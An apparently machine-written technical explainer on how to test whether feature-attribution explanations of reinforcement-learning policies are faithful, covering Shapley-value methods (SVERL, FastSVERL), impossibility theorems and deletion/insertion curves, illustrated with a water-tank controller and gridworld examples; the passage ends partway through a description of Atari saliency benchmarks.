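# Testing whether explanations of sequential decision-making policies are faithful: metrics and ground-truth benchmarks

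## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns from rewards how to choose one action after another. The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to an action. The policy is usually a neural network with too many weights for anyone to read, so researchers explain it indirectly, often by ranking the inputs by how much they mattered to a decision. Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is the degree to which such an explanation matches what actually drives the policy. A faithfulness metric is a test that scores this match.

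Most of these metrics come from work on classifiers, which make one prediction per input. A policy acts repeatedly, and its actions change the environment it must act in next. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that recent frameworks for evaluating explanations mainly suit static supervised learning and do not apply directly to policies in dynamic environments.

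### States, returns and values

At each time step the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes a state as a set of features, each with its own range of values. A feature might be a speed or the brightness of a pixel. A rollout is one run of the policy in its environment, from a starting state to the end of the episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, often with later rewards discounted:

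G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Researchers use the return to define three further quantities, which *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) sets out. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse action a is than the policy's average performance in that state.

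*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates these with a driving example. A vehicle navigates by road signs that show the direction and distance of its destination. Each action has a reward of −1, and arriving adds 10. At the second junction, the sign points left. Turning left reaches the destination and has a Q-value of 9, while turning right leads off the map and has a Q-value of −1. The vehicle's policy turns left, so V is 9 and the advantage of turning right is −10. At the first junction, the sign points right and the vehicle follows it, but turning left leads to the destination by a route of equal length, so both Q-values are 8 and both advantages are zero.

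### The tank

A controller with only two terms has the same parts and is easier to check by hand. A tank of water has a set level, and x(t) is the deviation from that level at step t. Water enters at a measured rate d = 1 and also, from some source without a gauge, at an unmeasured rate w = 0.1. The controller chooses the outflow u(t), so

x(t+1) = x(t) + d + w − u(t)

and its policy is

u = 0.5x + 1.0d.

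The policy's inputs are x and d, its action is u, and its task is to hold x near zero. Substituting the policy into the first equation gives x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 + 0.1 − 0.5x(t) − 1 = 0.5x(t) + 0.1. If the water starts at the set level, the deviation goes 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, and its distance from 0.2 halves at every step. At x = 0.2 the level stays constant, because u = 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 1 = 1.1, which equals the total inflow. The water settles slightly above the set level because the policy does not receive w as an input, so w affects the action only through the rise in x that it causes.

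### Feature attributions and saliency maps

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a prediction among the inputs. When the input is an image, researchers draw the numbers as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made such maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* for agents that play Atari games from the screen. They blur a small patch of the current frame, run the network on the original and blurred frames, and compare the two sets of raw action scores (which the network then converts into probabilities). The patch's saliency is half the squared distance between the two sets. They repeat this for patches every five pixels across the frame. Blurring the ball in Pong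 makes its position uncertain, which is roughly what deleting it should do. A grey square would also delete the ball, but it would add edges and a colour not in the original frame.

When a feature is deleted, a replacement value takes its place. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the population mean, a sample from the training data and a blurred image among the common choices, and they argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites earlier evidence that fixed replacement values can also confound faithfulness tests. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Because the rankings differ this much, anyone who wants to know what drives a policy has to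 test them.

### Faithful or merely convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who receives a model's prediction about reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

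Testing whether people work better with an explanation does not show whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

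Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate a strong expert at Atari games. For some agents, they added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely move. Control agents got random values in the same pixels. All the agents ended up at or above human scores, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the agents' saliency maps differed. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust player. With saliency maps added, 58.1% did, which is evidence that the maps help people. The evidence that the maps are faithful is that they highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that the researchers had good reason to expect to rely on them. The researchers inferred this reliance from how they trained the agents, and in some frames the maps also highlighted the ball.

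"Ground truth" here can mean known facts about the task or about the policy. Task ground truth covers which features determine reward or the best action in an environment, while policy ground truth covers which features a particular policy uses. The hint pixels show how the two can differ. In Breakout, the ball and paddle determine the score whichever agent is playing, but an agent that copies its moves from the hint pixels can score well without using either object. A map that highlights only the hint pixels would be correct for that agent, but a benchmark based on the ball and paddle would mark it wrong.

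In the tank example, the outflow that would bring the level back to zero in one step is u = x + d + w, so the task requires a full unit of outflow per unit of deviation, but the policy supplies only half a unit. An explanation that put equal weights on x and d would therefore be wrong about the policy, even though it would be right about the task. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human-provided gold labels for a related reason, which is that such labels record what a model should do, and a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes.

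For a real network nobody has the two-term formula. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) puts it, the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers fall back on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Most of the proxies start from an idea that Jacovi and Goldberg state plainly. A heat-map is a claim about which parts of the input matter more than others, and one can test the claim, for instance by erasing the parts it ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes. (Deletion curves do this step by step.)

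*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. Agreement requires the attribution's scores to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance. Validity requires that the model's training covered interventions of that family. The second condition matters because networks can respond strangely to inputs unlike those in their training. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), for example, reports that entirely black inputs can induce high confidence in an image classifier. However, a policy trained without masked frames fails the validity condition for masking, no matter how good the explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and they ask instead for measures of the degree of faithfulness, which may differ from one model, task or region of the input space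 to another.

### Behaviour, prediction and outcome

A classifier has one output to explain, but Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things that an explanation of a policy may be about: the action chosen (behaviour), the estimate of future return (prediction) and the return actually obtained (outcome). A feature can matter to one of these and not to another. When the vehicle reaches its first junction, the direction on the sign makes it turn right, so the direction affects behaviour, but it does not affect the outcome because the two routes are equally long. The distance on the sign may play no part in the turn, but an observer can use it to predict the return.

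Beechey and colleagues' other example is a game of noughts and crosses in which the agent and its opponent both play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw. In one position, the agent has to block the opponent from completing a line. Using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, they find that the opponent's two marks contribute most to the outcome, because an agent without that information could miss the block and lose. However, no square contributes to the prediction of the outcome, since the expected result is a draw from every position.

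Trained networks, too, can rely on different parts of the input to choose actions and to estimate value. Greydanus and colleagues drew separate maps for the parts of the network that do each, and the most salient regions were generally very different. Wang and colleagues also drew separate maps for a network that plays the racing game Enduro and computes value and advantage in separate streams. In their examples, the value stream responded to the score and to the road, especially near the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream responded when a car was immediately in front, which is when steering matters. Each map could be faithful, but only to the output it was drawn for.

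Many agents have no such separate streams. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that the outputs of a value-based agent encode the value of the state and the value of each action together. If a feature raises every Q-value by the same amount, it does not change the agent's choice, but a saliency map of any one Q-value will still highlight it. The map will then pass a test that measures changes in Q-values, even though it is useless as an explanation of behaviour.

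### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test alters a recorded state and measures only the policy's immediate output. For the tank, we change one number in a logged pair of x and d and compute u once. A closed-loop test alters the input while the policy runs, so that later states change too. The controller acts on the altered number, the water responds, and the next x comes from the tank instead of the log.

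In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) run closed-loop tests on robot policies that act on camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction. They restart the task from the same initial state, replace some of the inputs during chosen phases, and take every later observation fresh from the environment. They measure an outcome, whether the robot completes the task.

Open-loop tests are much easier to run, since they need only a log and a copy of the policy, and they may be enough for claims about behaviour. They cannot settle claims about outcomes. For example, if the sign at the vehicle's first junction were covered, an open-loop test could record a large change in the probability of turning right, but the return would stay the same. A similar problem arises in testing world models, which are learned simulators of an environment. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated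 for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) observes that many of them look strong when they predict from a true history but degrade sharply when they have to continue from their own predictions.

### Three difficulties that recur

Masking a feature usually creates an off-distribution input, one unlike the policy's training inputs, and the policy's output on it may mean little. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a model trained to classify single words that then receives a mask symbol instead of a word. The model has learned nothing about the symbol, so its answer, and any importance score computed from that answer, depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random initial weights. With policies, the masked input may even describe a state that cannot exist, and Beechey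 and colleagues consider changes in behaviour in such states uninterpretable.

Testing inputs one at a time can miss the importance of redundant inputs. On the vehicle's route, either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the correct turn. If a policy can use either, deleting only one changes nothing, so the test will score both as irrelevant. Redundant inputs can also occur at different times. Kim and Park look for cases in which information from a later phase of a robot's task makes up for information missing earlier.

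Changing one action also changes the states and actions that follow. If the tank's controller once releases 0.4 too much, the level is 0.4 lower at the next step than it would have been, then 0.2 lower, then 0.1, and the action differs at each of these steps. The measured effect of deleting an input at one step therefore includes the policy's later corrections, and an attribution computed on the recorded states may no longer apply to the new states.

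## What theory says a state feature can be credited with

Shapley values address redundant inputs by averaging what a feature adds to every combination of the other features. Beechey and colleagues have built a theory of explanation on them called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). SVERL has separate definitions of hiding a feature for behaviour, prediction and outcome, and a feature's credit depends heavily on which definition is used.

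### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 for games in which players form coalitions. A characteristic function v gives the payoff v(C) that each coalition C would get. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a parliament has 100 members and needs a simple majority to pass a vote. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, and party C has 2. The payoff is 1 if the vote passes and 0 if it fails, so any two parties get 1 and any party alone gets 0.

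Suppose the parties join one at a time in a random order. A party's Shapley value is the average rise in the payoff when it joins. In every order, the vote first passes when the second party joins. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3, even though one has only two seats.

For n players, the value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

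where the sum runs over every coalition C that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. With two players this reduces to

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

which is enough for every example below.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms together. Efficiency requires the players' values to add up to the payoff with all players minus the payoff with none. Linearity requires a player's value in a weighted sum of games to equal the weighted sum of its values in each game. Symmetry gives the same value to two players that always add the same amount to the payoff, and nullity gives zero to a player that never changes the payoff.

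To explain a policy, researchers treat the features as players and the policy's output as the payoff. But a policy network needs a complete input, so it has no output for a coalition C with features missing. Researchers therefore have to choose how to define the payoff v(C), and the axioms don't specify which definition to use.

The road-sign example shows how much depends on the decision. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. Beechey and colleagues imagine an Agent A that follows the direction if it can see it and otherwise guesses. Agent B turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, and otherwise guesses. When both features are visible, both agents always turn right, but their Shapley values for that action differ. Agent A's are 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, while Agent B's are 0.25 for each.

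### What SVERL hides, and where

All the SVERL definitions use the steady-state distribution, which is how often an agent following its policy visits each state, excluding states that end an episode.

For behaviour, v(C) is the average probability of the action over all states that match the current one on the features in C, weighted by how often the agent visits them. Beechey and colleagues prove that, among policies that use only those features, this average has the smallest expected squared difference from the original policy. For continuous actions, they use the policy's mean action instead of a probability, but they give no worked example.

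For prediction, v(C) is the same kind of average, but over estimates of the return. Some features are hidden only from the person or network estimating the return, while the agent still observes all of them.

For outcome, v(C) is the expected return when the agent acts using the behaviour average whenever it is in the state being explained and its full policy in every other state. An earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), also defines a global version in which the agent lacks the hidden features in every state.

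| Explanation | Payoff v(C) | When the agent acts without the hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Average action probability over matching states | In one hypothetical decision, with no rollout |
| Prediction | Average estimated return over matching states | Never |
| Outcome, local | Expected return from the state | On every visit to that state |
| Outcome, global | Expected return from the state | At every step of the rollout |

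The behaviour and prediction definitions correspond to open-loop tests, and both outcome definitions correspond to closed-loop tests, although the local outcome definition changes the policy in only one state.

### One gridworld, three sets of credits

Beechey and colleagues work through a gridworld with five states, each described by an x- and a y-coordinate. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The best move from state 1 is East, into state 2, and from there the agent goes North through states 3 and 4 to the goal. Each action gives a reward of −1, including a move into a wall, which leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 6 from state 1 and 7 from state 2. The agent spends 1/7 of its time in state 1, 2/7 in each of states 2, 3 and 4, and none in state 5.

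Suppose the agent is in state 1 and sees neither coordinate. It chooses East with probability 1/7 and North, which is blocked, with probability 6/7. On average it tries North six times before it moves East, so its expected return is 6 − 6 = 0. If it sees x, it can tell that it is in state 1, so it moves East at once and gets 6. If it sees only y, it could be in state 1 or in state 2, where it spends twice as much time. It therefore chooses East with probability 1/3, tries North twice on average and gets 4. With these returns, the two-player formula gives x a credit of ½[(6 − 0) + (6 − 4)] = 4 and y a credit of ½[(4 − 0) + (6 − 6)] = 2.

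The same grid also gives the behaviour and prediction credits by arithmetic:

| At state 1 | Neither seen | Only x | Only y | Both | Credit to x | Credit to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of East | 0.14 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Predicted return | 7.71 | 6 | 6.67 | 6 | −1.19 | −0.52 |
| Return obtained | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

x gets eight times as much credit as y for behaviour but only twice as much for outcome, because of the repeated attempts. If the agent lost sight of its coordinates for only one decision, a wrong move would reduce its return by only 1, and the outcome credits would also be 0.76 and 0.10. So how much y matters to the return is undefined until someone specifies how long the agent cannot see y.

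State 1 is the farthest visited state from the goal, so knowing its coordinates lowers the predicted return. The coordinates therefore receive negative credits, but this does not imply that the agent would do better without them.

An outcome credit can also be negative, which means that seeing the feature lowers the agent's expected return on average. In state 2, the expected return is 6.83 if the agent sees neither coordinate and 6.5 if it sees only y, because seeing y alone makes the agent more likely to believe it is in state 1 and should go East. The credits are 0.33 for x and −0.17 for y. A deletion test based on the assumption that removing an important feature always lowers performance would give the wrong result here.

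### Value functions as predictors

Before SVERL, several groups had computed Shapley values for an agent's value function, for instance in power-system control, using the SHAP software package. Beechey and colleagues argue that these values explain neither the agent's behaviour nor its performance. A value function estimates the return of the original policy, which has access to every feature. An agent that lost a feature would act differently and get a different return, but averaging the original estimates doesn't account for that change in behaviour.

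Their plainest example is a grid two squares wide and three high in which North is always the best action. Going North has a Q-value of 8 in both bottom squares and 9 in both middle squares. With neither coordinate known, the predicted return is 8.5, and learning from y that the agent is in the bottom row lowers it to 8, whether or not x is known. So y gets a credit of −0.5 in the bottom row. However, the agent goes North and gets a return of 8 from there with or without y, so y has no effect on behaviour or outcome.

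This grid has an unusually simple policy, so Beechey and colleagues also compared the two kinds of credit in all 80 states of a randomly built gridworld and found that the differences persisted.

They go further, claiming that Shapley values of a value function bear no relation to performance or behaviour, which seems too strong given their own later work. In a dice game from the 2025 paper, an agent can re-roll either of two dice, and it wins if they total 10 or more when the episode ends. When the dice show 3 and 6, the 3 gets a prediction credit of −0.22 and the 6 gets 0.23. In every state, a die has a negative credit exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. Prediction credits can therefore correspond to behaviour, but their definition doesn't guarantee this, so anyone using them to explain behaviour has to check.

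A feature's credit for behaviour does not reliably indicate its credit for performance either. In another of their gridworlds, x contributes more than y to the probability of the best action, but the two contribute equally to the return because seeing x also makes the worst action more likely.

The Taxi task, in which an agent picks up and delivers a passenger, shows why it is risky to read too much into these numbers. The 2023 paper reported that the taxi's y-coordinate mattered more to performance than its x-coordinate, and gave a sensible explanation involving penalties for picking up in the wrong place. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two values. They maintain that their original discussion was not entirely wrong but considered only some of the coalitions. The episode shows how easily people can find a plausible explanation for an attribution,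 even when they invented the method.

### Conditional and fixed replacement

SVERL fills in hidden features by conditional, or "on-manifold", replacement, which draws their values from visited states that match the visible features. Marginal, or "off-manifold", replacement also draws from visited states but ignores the visible features, so it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a sign that points right at a distance of 2 miles. Fixed replacement inserts the same value every time, such as zero.

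The choice between conditional and marginal replacement matters even for a function as simple as f(X₁, X₂) = X₁. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are always equal, and are +1 or −1 with equal probability. When both are +1, conditional replacement gives each a credit of 0.5, because it measures the information a feature carries about the output, and seeing either feature is enough to know the output. Marginal replacement gives 1 to X₁ and 0 to X₂, because it measures whether the function uses a feature.

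Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional replacement for policies because it avoids impossible states. They also doubt that the main advantage of marginal replacement, that it always gives unused features zero credit, matters much, because neural networks tend to use every input a little.

However, conditional replacement has a serious flaw for testing faithfulness, because it can credit a feature that the policy ignores. On the vehicle's route, the sign reads either "right, 10 miles" or "left, 2 miles", so either feature alone identifies the state. Conditional replacement therefore gives direction and distance 0.25 each at the first junction, for any policy that takes this route. These values are correct for Agent B but wrong for Agent A, which ignores the distance. An attribution can thus agree perfectly with SVERL and still be wrong about the policy ground truth.

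Replacing hidden features with fixed values usually brings back the off-distribution problem, because the agent never encountered those values in training. Beechey and colleagues also considered training a new policy for each set of visible features. Such a policy might fail to converge, and it would solve a new problem instead of reproducing the original agent's behavior, including its mistakes.

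### Approximating the values with FastSVERL

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires an average over all states for every subset of features, so the amount of computation grows with 2ⁿ times the number of states, where n is the number of features. For 36 features there are about 69 billion subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, which replaces the exact calculation with trained networks.

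One network learns the characteristic function. Its input is a state in which a special symbol replaces the hidden features, and it is trained to predict the policy's action probability for the complete state. Several complete states can produce the same input, so the best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is exactly the conditional v(C). The symbol is harmless here because it appears throughout training.

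Another network outputs the credits of all the features at once. Its training minimises the average of

[ v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

over states and subsets, where the sum covers the features in C and the subsets come up with frequencies derived from the Shapley weights. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features, so that efficiency holds. Beechey and Şimşek prove that for behaviour and prediction both networks reach the exact values if they are flexible enough and training finds the best solution.

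Outcome is harder because each pair of a state and a subset defines a slightly different policy with its own return. FastSVERL trains a single value network that takes the state under explanation and the subset as extra inputs. The network is trained with standard reinforcement-learning methods, which have no general proof of convergence.

All of this requires states visited by the policy being explained. When collecting new data is impractical, Beechey and Şimşek reuse states the agent stored during training, under older policies. They multiply each sample's loss by π(s, a)/πₜ(s, a), the probability of the stored action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. This reduced the error in their experiment, but fresh data from the current policy still gave better results. The ratio corrects for the choice of action but cannot supply states that the older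 policies never reached.

The accuracy test compared the networks' estimates with exact Shapley values in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared errors for the behaviour function, the outcome function and the outcome credits were all below 0.01. Networks trained on the output of other networks were less accurate than those trained on exact values. A mean squared error just below 0.01 would still mean a typical error of nearly 0.1, which for an action probability is as large as the whole behaviour credit of y in the gridworld above.

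In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, the behaviour networks took about 1.2 million and 0.7 million training updates, roughly as many as in versions with far fewer states. No one can compute exact values at that size, so the stable training loss is evidence that the networks converged, but not that their credits are correct. In a separate set of gridworlds, the number of updates grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. Beechey and Şimşek did not record the computing time or hardware.

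They also found a variant that skips the characteristic network and uses one randomly drawn matching state instead of the average. In the small game, it halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact characteristic values. Continuous states remain an open problem because a log of experience covers them only sparsely.

### The tank at steady state

The tank controller's states are continuous, but its formula is simple enough that no approximation is needed. Once the water has settled, x is 0.2, d is 1 and the action is 1.1 at every step. Conditional replacement averages the action over matching logged states. These are all identical, so v(C) is 1.1 whether C contains both inputs, one or neither, and level and inflow each get zero credit. Marginal replacement also gives zero, because the only values it can draw from this log are 0.2 for x and 1 for d.

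Replacement by zero gives a different answer:

| Inputs kept | Action |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Level only | 0.1 |
| Inflow only | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.1 |

The level's credit is ½[(0.1 − 0) + (1.1 − 1.0)] = 0.1, and the inflow's is ½[(1.0 − 0) + (1.1 − 0.1)] = 1.0. These match the two terms of the formula, but only because zero is a sensible reference here. If the gauge instead measured height above the floor, with the set level at 5, the controller would behave identically, but a reading of zero would mean an empty tank. The level's credit would then rise to 0.5 × 5.2 = 2.6, exceeding the inflow's.

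Including the period before the water settles helps only a little. If every episode started at the set level and lasted four steps, the levels would be 0, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and the average action would be 1.053. Conditional replacement would credit the level with −0.053 at the first step and +0.034 at the last. The inflow would still get zero at every step because it never changes, even though it has the larger coefficient.

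The level's four credits add up to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's behaviour credits always average to zero over the steady-state distribution, and so do its prediction credits. Averaging absolute values would prevent positive and negative credits from cancelling, but the average would still be zero for the settled tank, where each credit is already zero.

A conditional credit therefore depends on how much an input varied as well as on how strongly the policy responds to it. Many controllers are designed to hold variables steady, and the better a controller does this, the less those variables change in its logs. A credit near zero may mean that the policy ignores an input, or that it uses the input so well that the input no longer varies. Telling these apart requires disturbing the system or querying the policy at states outside the log.

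For example, a valve stuck at an outflow of 1.1 would produce the same settled log as the controller and the same conditional credits of zero, which are correct for the valve. If someone added enough water to raise the level by 0.4, the controller would remove the extra water within a few steps, but the tank with the stuck valve would keep it.

### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a reference distribution, which is the efficiency axiom with a particular baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature's attribution comes from its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, and so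 does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

The theorems also assume that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, someone who uses only the attributions to infer how the model would respond to a changed input can, in the worst case, do no better than random guessing.

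An altered version of the tank controller shows why. It differs from the original only at levels between 0 and 0.4. From 0.1 to 0.3, it uses 0.2 − 0.5x in place of 0.5x, and straight segments connect the ends of this stretch to the original line. The altered controller still releases 1.1 at a level of 0.2, and it agrees with the original at a level of zero. Replacing features with zero therefore gives the same credits as before, 0.1 for level and 1.0 for inflow. A reference distribution spread evenly over levels from −1 to 1 would not distinguish the controllers either, because the change raises the output below 0.2 exactly as much as it lowers it above 0.2.

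Near 0.2, however, the original controller lets out more water when the level rises, so a small disturbance halves at every step. The altered controller lets out less water when the level rises, so the disturbance grows by half at every step. The attributions are identical even though only the original controller keeps the tank stable.

Much of this carries over to policies. In any single state, an action probability, a mean action or a value estimate is an ordinary function of the features, so the theorems apply to behaviour and prediction credits that satisfy both conditions. Conditional Shapley values can fall outside the theorems when features are correlated, because they give credit to features that a function does not use. Conditional behaviour credits still face the underlying difficulty, because they depend only on what the policy does in states it visits and so cannot distinguish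 two policies that agree there and differ everywhere else. The theorems do not transfer directly to outcome credits, whose baseline is not an average of the value function.

These worst-case results do not imply that trained policies usually contain kinks like the one in the altered controller, and an attribution may well be a decent guide to a smooth policy. But one cannot tell from the attribution alone whether the policy is smooth. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out. For the tank, one query at a level of 0.3 is enough to distinguish the controllers, because the original releases 1.15 and the altered one releases 1.05.

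## Deletion and insertion curves on recorded states

The most common faithfulness test also relies on repeated queries. A deletion curve shows how a policy's output changes as the tester removes features from one recorded input, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and adds the features back in the same order. If the ranking is right, the output should fall early on the first curve and rise early on the second. Both versions of the test are open-loop, because the tester records the policy's immediate output and never carries out the action.

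*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the deletion and insertion curves their usual form, for image classifiers. Researchers had often scored a saliency map by whether its brightest point fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, so a map that highlights the road can be correct and still fail the box test. They wanted a score that depends only on the model.

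### The procedure

To draw a deletion curve, a tester does the following:

1. Rank the features from most to least important according to the explanation.
2. Put a replacement value in place of the next N features.
3. Query the model on the altered input and record its output. For a classifier, this is the probability of the class it predicted for the original input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no original features remain.
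5. Plot the output against the fraction of features replaced, and take the area under the curve.

A small area is good. Insertion runs the other way, from a fully replaced input to the original, and a large area is good.

Petsiuk and colleagues use different replacement values for the two tests. In deletion they set pixels to zero rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. In insertion they start from a blurred copy of the image to avoid the sharp edges that appear when pixels are restored on a plain grey canvas. An oval group of pixels restored that way might lead the classifier to predict a balloon. They report that starting from blur raised every method's score.

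The RISE paper also proposes an explanation method of the same name, which covers the image with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence when that pixel is visible. For one ImageNet classifier, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations and gradients, had 0.123 and 0.677.

### The tank's curves

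In the settled tank, the level deviation x is 0.2, the inflow d is 1 and the action is 1.1. With zero as the replacement value, there are only two possible deletion curves:

| Order of deletion | Original action | After one deletion | After both | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow, then level | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Level, then inflow | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.775 |

Each deletion covers half of the horizontal axis, so the first area is ½ × (1.1 + 0.1)/2 + ½ × (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.325. Ranking inflow first gives the smaller area, which agrees with the Shapley credits of 1.0 and 0.1 under the same replacement. Insertion also supports this ranking, with an area of 0.775 when inflow is added first and 0.325 when the level is added first. Adding inflow first takes the action from 0 to 1.0 and then to 1.1.

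The areas depend only on the order of the features. An explanation that gave inflow 0.51 and level 0.50 would score the same as one that gave them 1.0 and 0.1, even though the first would be badly wrong about the size of the level's contribution.

### Actions that are numbers

As evidence is deleted, a classifier's confidence usually falls from a high value towards zero, but a continuous action can start at any value and move in either direction. Suppose the water is 1 below the set level, so that x is −1 and the action is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Deleting the level raises the action to 1.0. Deleting the inflow lowers it to −0.5, a negative outflow, which a valve cannot produce. The level clearly matters, but deleting it increases the area under the curve, so an explanation that ranks it first scores worse on the original test.

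Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, adapt the curves to numerical outputs. For deletion, they replace the features in order of signed effect, from the one whose replacement should lower the output most to the one whose replacement should raise it most. They then measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining the first and last outputs. Insertion uses the opposite order and counts the area above the line.

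For the settled tank, the line runs from 1.1 to 0, and the area under it is 0.55. Deleting inflow first therefore scores 0.55 − 0.325 = 0.225, and deleting the level first scores −0.225. Hama and colleagues prove that a random order scores zero on average whenever the function is additive, meaning a sum of functions of one feature each. The tank's policy is additive, so a ranking with a positive score is better than chance. When features interact, a random order's average score on either test alone can differ from zero, although its deletion and insertion scores still add up to zero on average.

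For an additive function, ranking features by Shapley value also gives the best possible score, but interactions can change this. In an example by Hama and colleagues, three features raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 when each is inserted alone, and the first two partly cancel when both are present. If the cancellation lowers the output by 1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Inserting the third feature before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which has a larger area under the curve, so the correct Shapley ranking does not get the best insertion score. Hama and colleagues regard neither measure as wrong, since the two count interactions differently.

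The adapted curves were tested on house prices in Bangalore and on particle-physics data. For the houses, the features of one house were replaced with those of another real house rather than with zeros. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored best overall, and integrated gradients came close with much less computation.

Applying these curves to policies also requires choosing how to score changes in the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that, with numerical outputs, someone has to specify which changes count in the explanation's favour. Unlike a higher class probability, which is evidence for the class, a larger outflow is not evidence for anything. For a robot arm with seven motors, someone also has to decide how to combine seven changes into one number.

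### Five saliency methods on four Atari agents

Huber and colleagues ran what they believe to be the first computational comparison of how faithful saliency maps are to deep reinforcement-learning agents. They trained deep Q-networks on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Each network receives the last four frames of the game and outputs a Q-value for every action. This kind of agent plays Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Pac-Man and Frostbite badly.

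The five methods included RISE and Noise Sensitivity, which is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. Occlusion Sensitivity covers a small square of the screen with a plain colour and records how far the chosen action's Q-value falls. LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of patches, and fits a linear model to the results.

The remaining method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is the only one of the five built to isolate the choice of action. It converts the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function and measures Δp, the drop in the chosen action's probability when part of the screen is altered. It also computes

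K = 1 / (1 + KL)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the relative probabilities of the other actions have changed. The saliency is 2KΔp / (K + Δp), the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is high only when the alteration affects the chosen action and leaves the balance among the others alone.

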